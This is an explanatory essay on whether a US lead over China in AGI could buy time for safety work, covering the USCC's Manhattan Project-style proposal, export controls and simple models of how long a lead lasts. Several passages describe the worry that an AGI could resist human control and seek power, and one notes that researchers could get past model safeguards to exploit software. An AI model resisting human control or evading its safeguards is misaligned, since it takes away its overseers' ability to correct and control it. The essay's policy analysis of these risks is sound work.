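# A US lead over China in AGI as a safety buffer: the Manhattan Project proposal, export controls and the dispute over how a lead would be used

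## What a national AI lead is and how it could buy time for safety

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across all cognitive domains. Companies in the United States and China build the most capable AI systems, and many people in American politics and industry believe the United States must stay ahead of China on the way to AGI, usually for military and economic reasons. Some also argue that a large lead would give the leading country time to slow down and make its systems safe, which it would not have with a rival close behind. A safety buffer is the part of a lead that a country can give up in this way without falling behind.

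Much of the work done in that time would be alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. The worry behind this work is that a badly designed AGI could resist human control and seek power, and that humans might never regain control. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) share this worry with many of the people they criticise.

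### The people in the debate

US officials in both parties believe the country is in an AI race with China. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), by two law professors who reject that idea, collects examples. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 makes global dominance the goal. Vice President JD Vance has warned that if America paused for safety, Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Chuck Schumer, who leads the Democrats in the Senate, has said that a country behind China on AI will be behind everywhere. Many such officials are China hawks, meaning that they see China as a strategic adversary and favour strong measures to keep it behind.

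Congress also takes advice from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body created in 2000 that cannot make policy. In 2024 the USCC called for a Manhattan Project-style AGI programme. *Two Loops* (2026), a later paper from its research staff, describes a contest over AI that will shape the global balance of power for decades.

AI companies warn that their own products are dangerous, but they also want the United States to stay ahead. They have a commercial stake in arguing for a US lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that OpenAI has used the race with China as an argument against copyright rules. Safety researchers disagree about the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* accepts that it matters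 who wins, but argues that safety measures would affect the race so little that even the direction of the effect is unclear.

### The model lead and the compute lead

The model lead is how many months the best US models are ahead of the best Chinese ones. From 2023 to the end of 2025, it averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14, according to the research group Epoch AI. In April 2026, CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

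Then in July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the top US models in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding. The news site Axios covered the result in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found US models well ahead in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best US models reached 28.5. So in the same month, the US lead was close to nothing in front-end coding but substantial in cyberattacks.

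The most recent figure comes from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, who took the score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model whose weights anyone can download, and looked back to the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had matched it. On 3 December 2026 the answer was 93 days. It had been 64 days when the weights came out on 4 November. The increase is just the 29 days that had passed since, so part of any such reading depends on where the two countries are in their release cycles. The choice of test matters too. The Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth in the world on the old version of one widely used index and twelfth on the new one, with 47 points against 65 for the leader. (祁 thinks the new version is fairer, because it puts more weight on long, difficult work.)

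Three to eight months seems a reasonable range for the overall lead in 2026, at least among publicly available models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Those models matter most for a safety buffer, because a leader that slowed down would be slowing work on systems it had not yet released.

The compute lead is how much more AI computing power the United States has than China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. That is a far bigger advantage than a lead of a few months in models would suggest. 祁 credits Chinese engineers with keeping the model gap small by getting more out of fewer chips. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, acknowledges their talent but also blames loopholes in export controls (US rules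 that restrict the sale abroad of advanced chips and related technology) and distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another.

In the safety argument, the model lead is the number of months the US is ahead today, and the compute lead affects how quickly China could catch up. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that energy, talent and compute are the critical resources and that China meaningfully lags only on compute. TIME adds that if China had more chips, its plentiful electricity could become critical.

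### Three reasons for wanting a lead

The first reason to want a lead is power. Chhabra told the senators that American military, intelligence, economic and scientific leadership may depend on winning at the AI frontier. The second is the chance to set rules for others. The AI Action Plan starts from the claim that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards, and Anthropic, in its paper on 2028, wants democracies to write the rules and norms. The third is that a lead could provide time for safety work.

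People often cite power and time together as reasons to want a lead, but they lead to different choices once a country is ahead. Someone who wants power has every reason to keep the whole lead, while someone who wants time benefits only by giving some of it up. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, explicitly favors power, holding that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment. A person can agree with him that America must lead and still reject the idea of using that lead as a buffer.

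All three reasons appear in an influential early statement of the buffer idea, now mainly of historical interest. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, released *Situational Awareness*, a manuscript that predicted AGI as soon as 2027. Its chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, argues that once AI can do AI research, progress may accelerate so sharply that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, follows within months. Whoever has it would dominate everyone else militarily. Those months would also be the most dangerous for safety, and the leader may need to delay by, say, six months, or move a large share of its compute to alignment. In a close race nobody would dare do either, and a treaty would not hold because the reward for breaking it would be too great. The chapter concludes that the democracies need a lead large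 enough to "cash in" part of it for safety.

Aschenbrenner compared a two-year lead with a two-month lead, which he thought would leave no margin for safety. He also wanted the United States to offer China a deal once the outcome was clear, with noninterference and a share of the benefits in exchange for safety norms and nonproliferation. He thought China could steal the lead unless the laboratories improved their security very soon. The widest gap Epoch AI has found between public US and Chinese models for the period since 2023 is 14 months, which is shorter than the two-year lead he considered healthy.

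Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested on the podcast ChinaTalk in early 2025 that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe and still be ahead. If the two countries were about even, he said, neither would have a reason to stop. He called this a guess that might prove futile.

### The argument in four premises

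Both versions rest on the same four premises:

1. The United States has a lead over China or can get one.
2. It can hold that lead against theft and copying.
3. Whoever controls the lead will slow down and use the time for safety.
4. The added time reduces the risk.

The next section examines the Commission's programme, which would be one way to get the lead in premise 1. The section on export controls examines whether premises 1 and 2 hold, and the section on how a lead would be used does the same for premises 3 and 4.

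Some people dispute Premise 4, though it looks obvious. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum support it by arguing that if development runs twice as fast, each generation of models stays at the frontier for half as long, so researchers have half as long to learn from it before something more dangerous replaces it. They also report the opposing view that alignment research mostly advances when models do. On this view, researchers need capable systems to study, and may need them as assistants, so slowing the models would slow the safety work as well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that some precautions are political, such as legislation or an agreement with China, and that better models won't speed these up very much.

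The opposing view seems to be more about when to use a buffer than whether to have one. If strong models make safety research more productive, the leader should save its buffer until it has those models.

### How long a lead lasts

Suppose both countries have been advancing at the same speed and the leader is L months ahead. The leader then slows to a fraction s of its old speed while the follower keeps its pace. The follower gains 1 − s months on the leader every month, so the lead runs out after L/(1 − s) months.

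If a country with a 12-month lead slows to half its rival's speed, the rival catches up after 24 months. If spies steal enough at the start to halve the lead to six months, the rival catches up after 12.

Only 12 of the 24 months in the first case are extra time for safety, because the leader still makes 12 months' worth of full-speed progress in that time. The extra time equals L for any s below 1. The leader could use all of it on one generation of models by stopping completely, or spread it over a year's worth of progress by running at half speed. On the 2026 figures, the United States could gain at most three to eight months, and it would have no lead left at the end. A leader that wants to finish in front has to use less than its full lead, which is why Amodei proposed using six months of a 24-month lead.

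The calculation assumes that the follower's speed stays the same whatever the leader does, but the follower could speed up or slow down. Let f be the follower's speed as a fraction of the old common speed. If f is greater than s, the lead lasts L/(f − s) months. Otherwise, the follower never catches up.

| Case | Lead at the start (months) | Leader's speed | Follower's speed | Lead lasts (months) |
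|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower unaffected | 12 | 0.5 | 1 | 24 |
| Theft halves the lead | 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 12 |
| Follower depends on copying and slows too | 12 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 48 |
| Follower gets new chips | 12 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 12 |

(The follower's speeds in the last two rows are illustrations, not estimates.)

A follower that copies the leader slows down when the leader does, because there is less to copy. Arbel and Tokson give evidence that Chinese laboratories have relied on copying to some degree. OpenAI's o1 showed in September 2024 that letting a model reason at length before it answers improves its results, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Anthropic has reported distillation campaigns by three Chinese companies that involved more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Blocking distillation should protect the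 lead, but as 祁 observes, it also forces Chinese companies to rely on their own methods, and a follower with its own methods has less reason to slow down when the leader does.

Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as the US company Nvidia in 2026, so a sudden Chinese acceleration would probably have to come from foreign chips, bought or smuggled. Aschenbrenner feared that a follower could overtake the leader more quickly by stealing an AI able to do AI research and using it with less caution than its owner.

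How much time a lead buys also depends on how the country got it. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a country can stay ahead by accelerating or by holding its rival back, and that the more it accelerates, the less time it has to be careful. For example, a country that doubles its speed for a year gains 12 months on its rival, but if it then stops for a year, it ends up where it would have been without speeding up. The pause gives it a year to study more capable models, which may be useful, but it gains no time overall, whereas it would by holding its rival back.

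### The objection that there is no finish line

Arbel and Tokson argue that there is nothing to win in AI competition because it has no end point, unlike the space race, which ended with the Moon landing. They say weapons have always spread to rivals with the means to build them, and software spreads faster. In their view, the only lasting victory would be to disable China permanently, by conquest or the threat of annihilation, and they doubt that officials who talk of winning mean this. They also expect little from self-improving AI, since returns in technology usually diminish. They concede that a lead is "worth having", but no more so than a lead in any other competitive industry.

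This is a strong objection to the power reason. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a race could be won by gaining an advantage big enough for world domination, but they doubt that reaching AGI slightly earlier would provide one. But a lead only has to provide time to serve as a safety buffer. If the United States is a year ahead and uses the year well, China catching up afterwards doesn't matter for this purpose.

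Two parts of the objection still apply. If knowledge leaks as readily as Arbel and Tokson think, premise 2 is doubtful. And without a finish line, the danger may come more than once. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the first AGI might turn out safe and a later, more powerful system might not. A country that had used its whole lead on the first system would have none left for the later one. Aschenbrenner's answer was to make the deal with China while the lead lasted. Leaks could also help a little, because safety methods spread too. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he would be happy to see DeepSeek copy Anthropic's safety methods.

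## The Commission's call for a Manhattan Project-style AGI programme

The USCC advises Congress on how trade and economic relations with China affect national security. Its annual report, the *2024 Report to Congress*, came out on 19 November 2024 with 32 recommendations. The first was that Congress should create and fund a programme for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. It would be modelled on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. All 12 commissioners voted for the report, but they were voting on it as a whole, so the unanimous vote doesn't show that each of them would have put AGI first.

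### Contracts and priority orders

The USCC named two tools for the programme. One was broad authority for the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. Congress usually funds the government a year at a time, but a company is more willing to build an expensive data centre if it knows the government will still be paying in year four.

The other was a "DX rating" for AI-related goods. Under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the government can mark an order as a priority, and the supplier must put it ahead of ordinary orders. DX is the higher of the two ratings, so a DX order also goes ahead of most other defence orders. If a manufacturer had promised its next batch of electrical transformers to a commercial customer, it would have to supply the AGI project first if the project placed a DX order for them.

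The USCC left almost everything else open. Commissioner Michael Kuiken, who proposed the idea, told Axios that the programme would have to work through contracts with AI companies, as the Apollo program and the Manhattan Project had, and that the details were up to the executive branch (*US China commission pushes race to AGI*, 2025). Covering the report's release for Reuters, Tong noted that the report gave no specific investment strategy (*US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*).

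A programme like this could help with premise 3, which requires whoever controls the lead to slow down. Competing companies find it hard to slow down alone, but a government paying all of them could write a pause into their contracts. The government might also be able to stop anyone outside the project from continuing. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the Defense Production Act, the law behind the priority ratings, might let a government project take so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. People disagree about whether this would work in practice.

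### No provision for safety

The recommendation contains no safety duty, no rule about when to slow down and no plan for using the time that a lead would provide. Its only standard for speed is "a pace and scale consistent with the goal of U.S. AGI leadership". Other recommendations mention safety testing, but for consumer products and medical devices imported from China. The journalist Garrison Lovely, who criticised the 793-page report on the day it came out, found only a handful of mentions of AGI in it, all in passages recommending the race. If he is right, no other part of the report explains how to make AGI safe either.

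The USCC's mandate may partly explain this, since Congress set it up to study China, not AI. But the commissioners had thought about the danger by the time they were promoting the idea. When Axios asked Kuiken whether humans could lose control of AGI, he acknowledged that there were risks to confront along the way, and said he would rather the US government had this capability than the Chinese government. His preference for who should have AGI didn't address whether anyone could control it. Of the three reasons for wanting a lead, he gave the one about power.

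Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether a centralised project is a good idea, describes what a safer one would need. Technical teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous capability. Development would stop at defined risk thresholds. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could refuse to approve a new training run, and the project would keep the option of giving up the race if safety proved too hard. The USCC was writing to Congress, so it was well placed to ask for such a board.

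Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes a division to track rivals' progress. A government that wants to use its lead as a safety buffer needs to know how large the lead is to decide how much of it to give up.

### The evidence that China was racing

Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI," according to Tong. Helberg was then a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military. Lovely found nothing in the Commission's report to support the claim. The report describes China's wish to lead the world in AI, which Lovely argued is different from trying to build AGI. Lovely also found some basic errors in the report, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed.

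The errors are embarrassing but have little bearing on what China is doing. The missing evidence is more serious, although the USCC received classified briefings and may have known more than it could publish. Lovely didn't claim to know that China was not racing.

Most of the public evidence since then suggests that the Chinese state has other priorities. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want to use AI as a general-purpose technology in manufacturing, healthcare and other sectors. Chan does see a Manhattan Project-like programme in China, but its aim is self-sufficiency in chips. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI, and that the government has made no concerted move to centralise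 computing power, which a serious state effort would require. The USCC's own staff came to a similar view in *Two Loops*, which explains that the Chinese term often translated as AGI refers to broadly capable AI, with goals such as higher manufacturing productivity, without the same focus on rivalling human cognition.

Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI, but they have much less money to spend on it than their American rivals. According to Chan, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Even Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a witness at the same hearing who wanted tougher action, called China a "fast-following adversary" whose ambitions are greater than its abilities.

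None of this rules out a secret programme or a change of policy, but Kuiken's case didn't depend on evidence of either. He told Axios that the United States should assume that China's progress could surprise it at any time, and shouldn't wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that China was further ahead than they thought. This is a reasonable way to think about a dangerous rival, but it makes a safety buffer very hard to use, because someone who always assumes that China may be closer than it looks will never believe that there are six months to spare.

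AI companies had been making similar claims for years. Transformer reports that in 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman warned US intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete with it. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America had to win "the AI War". Scale AI and Palantir both hold large military contracts, a financial interest that doesn't disprove such claims but is a good reason to ask for evidence.

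The original Manhattan Project shows how wrong such claims can be. Many of its scientists joined because they feared Germany would get the bomb first, and in 1942 some of them thought Germany was ahead. Germany decided that year not to attempt a full-scale bomb programme. In late 1944 an Allied intelligence team found German papers in Strasbourg that showed how little progress there had been. The Americans now knew they were years ahead, but they didn't slow down. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned that Germany had no bomb programme, but almost all his colleagues stayed, and they tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. This is a discouraging precedent for premise 3, though it isn't a clean test of what a leader does with a lead, because the United States was still at war with Japan.

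### The Manhattan Trap

A month after the USCC's report, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind a race are reasons not to race. The paper is about superintelligence rather than AGI. They assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, care most about their own survival and understand what superintelligence could do.

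The claim that superintelligence would give one country a decisive advantage rests on two strong assumptions. Superintelligence would have to make nuclear deterrence useless, since otherwise a country with nuclear weapons could still defend itself. It would also have to arrive in a sudden jump, because with gradual progress other countries could keep up or intervene in time.

Now suppose that China believes all this and sees an American project getting close. It has a strong reason to attack before the project succeeds. The attack wouldn't have to be nuclear: a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres might seem less dangerous than waiting. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid this, and none of them helps the case for racing:

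- China might not realise what superintelligence would mean. But then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either.
- The United States might hide its progress. This is unlikely to work with a project that needs enormous data centres and a great deal of power.
- China might hold off because it thinks it can win. That requires a very close race, in which the safety buffer would be "completely absent".

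The safety argument has a problem, because a lead long enough to provide time for safety work also gives China a reason to attack. A shorter lead is less provocative but leaves little or no time for that work.

Chinese spying shrinks the US lead but also makes an attack less likely, because China can keep pace by stealing research instead of using force. If China can't steal the research, force becomes more attractive. When only the United States had the atomic bomb, from 1945 to 1949, the Soviet Union spied and built its own bomb rather than attacking. However, the early American arsenal was small and didn't threaten to leave the Soviet Union permanently helpless, so the comparison with superintelligence is limited.

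Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely humans are to lose control of superintelligence, but they argue that the risk is greater if those racing to build it are right about its power. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would be catastrophic if nobody could control it. The sudden jump in ability would also leave very little time to develop control methods, and those that worked on weaker systems might fail on much stronger ones. Racing makes this worse by moving people and computing power from safety to capabilities.

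Even if the project avoided war and kept its system under control, the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over China, which would make a coup much easier. People who want America to win usually want to protect democracy from authoritarian rule, but a fast, secret project would give the public and its representatives little chance to oversee it.

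The argument works best against people like Aschenbrenner, who think superintelligence would bring complete military dominance. The USCC, however, asked for AGI, and Helberg told Reuters only that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. Katzke and Futerman concede that a country might benefit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, in which case building it first could matter less. Hawks who expect a smaller advantage from AGI can therefore avoid the argument, but they then have a weaker case for a Manhattan Project.

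*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI's Wang, objects to a Manhattan Project for superintelligence mainly because it assumes that rivals would let it succeed rather than sabotage it. In their view, rivals would start with spying and covert interference with training runs, and could go on to cyberattacks on power plants or physical attacks on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and hope that it would discourage any country from trying to dominate the others. Schmidt and Wang had both warned loudly about China, and all three still want the United States to compete with it in AI and chips, but they oppose an open bid for a monopoly on superintelligence.

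### The reply that restraint must be mutual

Hawks reply that China won't stop just because the United States does. Randall Schriver, then the USCC's vice chair, told Axios that he wasn't concerned about the lack of regulation at that point and that he would worry more if the United States were complacent while China surged ahead.

Katzke and Futerman accept this logic. In one of their examples, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which the United States considers just as bad. A government that cares most about its own survival will then go ahead. By the same reasoning, it would hold back if it could get the chance of China building superintelligence below 10%, for instance through an agreement that each side could verify.

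They call this a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. The table shows their illustrative payoffs, with the American payoff first.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let p be the probability that China holds back. The United States can expect 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so on these numbers it should hold back if p is more than 1/9, or about 11%.

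The result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that payoff is raised to 9, the United States must be more than 50% confident that China is holding back before holding back is its own better choice. At 10 or above, racing is at least as good as holding back whatever China does, so trust doesn't help. The disagreement is therefore largely about how good winning alone would be. Hawks who expect a safe victory for democracy would choose a high number, while Katzke and Futerman choose a low one because they expect war, loss of control or a coup.

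They also think an agreement would be easier to verify than hawks suppose, because satellites can detect large data centres. They admit that verification would get harder if developers could spread training across many sites or use far less computing power.

A safety buffer doesn't require trust between rivals. A country that is a year ahead can give up six months of its lead whether or not its rival cooperates, provided that nobody attacks it or steals from it. So the hawks' reply is a good argument against stopping for so long that China overtakes the US, but it doesn't explain why a programme meant to create a lead should have no plan to use part of it for safety.

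### What became of the proposal

Congress does not appear to have set up the programme. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project, is meant to use AI in scientific research, not to build AGI.

The administration's AI Action Plan seeks dominance mainly through wide adoption of American technology, according to Transformer, and it calls for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres and more government purchases of AI. The plan also supports research into how AI systems work and how to control them, but it doesn't propose slowing development or setting aside part of a lead for this research. Some Trump officials didn't think AGI was close. White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea that it was imminent "a distraction", and David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said that winning meant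 a world running on American technology. A lead in market share doesn't provide a safety buffer, because American companies could have most of the world's customers and still be only three months ahead of the best Chinese model.

In 2026, members of Congress made more modest proposals. An amendment proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in June would have the Pentagon's chief AI office set up a unit to monitor China's progress towards AGI. The U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), a bill from Jon Husted and Mark Warner, would require a report on China's AI power. Neither would create an AGI programme, but both could help the government measure the US lead. By November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) was more concerned about the Chinese open-weight models that many American businesses already use.

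The public recommendations in the USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) do not repeat the call for an AGI programme, though one recommendation on technology competition is classified. The public technology proposals cover biotechnology, export controls, quantum computing and manufacturing. The nearest equivalent is a national goal called "Quantum First", which Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) focused on. The USCC's case for it resembles the case for an AGI programme. It presumes that China is racing to build quantum computers that can break codes and is probably hiding its best work, and warns that being second could do irreversible harm.

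The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) came out on 18 November 2026, with chapters on China's use of data and its bid to control every layer of AI technology. Radio Free Asia (2026) reports that it contains 30 recommendations. The AI proposals described in Radio Free Asia's coverage concern security checks on Chinese open-weight models and conditions on chip exports, and the coverage mentions no AGI programme. Schriver now chairs the USCC and Kuiken is vice chair, so a change of leadership alone would not explain dropping the idea. According to the Chinese news site Guancha, Kuiken told Reuters in August that the USCC's most important recommendation was a national data strategy.

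## Whether export controls can create and hold a lead

The United States has restricted China's access to AI chips since October 2022. Export controls, unlike a Manhattan Project, would lengthen the US lead by slowing China down, so American companies wouldn't have to hurry.

### How fewer chips could mean a longer lead

Models improve fairly predictably as companies train them with more computing power. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei gives the example that a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. A company short of chips must do smaller training runs. It also runs fewer experiments, so it finds fewer of what Amodei calls compute multipliers, improvements that give the same result for less money. Its models then improve more slowly, and if the company is Chinese, the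 US lead grows.

How much the lead grows depends on how quickly AI gets cheaper. Amodei guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. If so, a company with a quarter of its rival's compute can match the rival's current model in about a year. With a compute lead of k to 1, the delay is log k / log 4 years. The delay is shorter if both sides are also adding chips, falling to log k / log 8 years if both double their compute every year.

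| Compute lead | Delay if compute stays constant (months) | Delay if both sides double their compute every year (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 to 1 | 10 | 6 |
| 7 to 1 | 17 | 11 |
| 11 to 1 | 21 | 14 |

This is only a rough guide, since it assumes that both sides know the same techniques and put the same share of their chips into their best model. It fits the one case for which Amodei gave both numbers. He guessed that the major US companies had two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek, and thought that DeepSeek's V3 came close to American models that were seven to ten months older. For that ratio of chips, the table gives four to ten months.

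Each doubling of the US advantage in compute adds only four to six months to its lead in AI. To lead by two years, the US would need 16 times as much compute as China if both sides' compute stayed constant, and 64 times as much if both doubled theirs every year. If China doubled its compute relative to America's, it would gain four to six months, compared with a total US lead of about three to eight months in 2026.

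### The controls since 2022

During Donald Trump's first term, the United States pressed the Netherlands to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. In October 2022, the Biden administration went much further by requiring a licence to ship cutting-edge chips to China and refusing applications by default (Pensalwar et al., 2026, *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls*).

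The first rules restricted chips only if they combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia made the H800, with slower connections, and sold it to China until the government restricted those sales too in October 2023. Amodei told ChinaTalk that Anthropic had noticed early on that developers could work around the slower connections when training models. Later rounds of controls covered more chipmaking tools and many more Chinese companies. In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and some model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The Trump administration announced in May that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

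In December 2025, Trump loosened the chip controls to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, but not its more advanced Blackwell chips, to approved Chinese buyers. The US government would take 25% of the revenue. Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s under these licences, though it made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter.

For less than three weeks in June 2026, the controls also covered AI models. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. The reason was cybersecurity. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another US company had warned officials that researchers could get past the safeguards and use the models to find and exploit software vulnerabilities.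 Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

The Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and it had told companies in three earlier advisory opinions that using software remotely was not an export. It exempted some trusted partners on 26 June and, as DW reported, lifted the controls at the end of the month.

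The newest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers rented chips. BIS (2026), the Commerce bureau that runs the controls, wants to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the restrictions. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide Chinese companies with significant computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H200s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Sellers now also need a licence to supply most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the US government thinks chips sold there may end up in China.

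The same rule repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including its category for model weights. The June order is also gone, so the controls cover chips, chipmaking tools and large-scale remote computing, but not the models.

Congress may soon write stricter limits into law. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, House and Senate leaders have agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill:

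- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, with 150 days for allies to align their own rules.

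Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Congress had not yet passed them.

### The safety case for controls

Amodei's January 2025 essay was mainly about geopolitical power and did not mention slowing down. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips and to arrive, most likely, in 2026 or 2027. If China could get the chips, he argued, it would have such systems too, and might put more of its talent and money into military uses than the United States would. If it couldn't, the US and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI can help to build better AI.

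Amodei made the safety case on ChinaTalk that February. He worried about evenly matched rivals partly because of the effect on American legislation. Opponents of AI safety laws had argued that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down, and Amodei thought they were "absolutely correct". A lead over China would weaken that argument. Congress could then bind all the American companies with the same law, whereas nobody can impose one on both the United States and China.

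Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) makes the same case at greater length. It argues that if Chinese companies are level or close behind, American companies will feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate. Anthropic also thinks the Chinese companies are less careful. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. Anthropic believes the United States may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it acts now against smuggling, offshore computing and distillation.

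Anthropic supports this with figures from other people's work:

- Huawei's output of computing power will fall from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027. Anthropic credits this to "an analysis" of the two companies' product plans.
- The United States will have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightens the controls. This comes from "one study".
- The best US models are at least several months ahead, an estimate that Anthropic calls uncertain.

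Anthropic doesn't show how it arrived at 12 to 24 months. In the table above, a compute lead of 11 to 1 gives 14 to 21 months, so Anthropic's range is plausible if the controls work as intended.

Anthropic also competes with the companies it wants to restrict. Cheap Chinese models can take its customers, and rules against distillation would protect its products. But it gave up some business in September 2025, when it stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Nvidia has the opposite interest, and lobbied in 2025 to remove an earlier chip bill from the defence package.

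The company's argument changes with the audience. In December 2025 its head of national security, Chhabra, told senators that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important factor they could control. He urged them to oppose H200 sales, which Trump allowed later that month. He based his case on military power and democratic values, and asked how America could keep China behind "for as long as possible". He never proposed using any of the lead to slow down. Even the 2028 paper presents the lead mostly as a way to set rules and norms, and it calls for democracies to adopt AI faster in the meantime.

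Some of Chhabra's numbers are hard to reconcile with the later ones. He put the best US-designed chips at around four times the power of China's best and said companies likely produced 100 times as many of them, which would make the production advantage about 400 to 1. Huawei at 4% of Nvidia implies 25 to 1. The years and companies differ, but the gap is a reason not to rely on any single figure. Production figures also don't measure China's access to chips, because it uses many that it didn't make.

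### Why the model lead is still small

Epoch AI's figures on the location of AI compute added since 2022 suggest that the US has about seven times as much compute as China. In the table, that ratio corresponds to a lead of 11 to 17 months, well above the three to eight months seen in 2026. National totals may exaggerate the US advantage, because American companies divide their chips among several competing laboratories and need many of them to serve customers. Chinese companies have also found ways around their shortage of chips.

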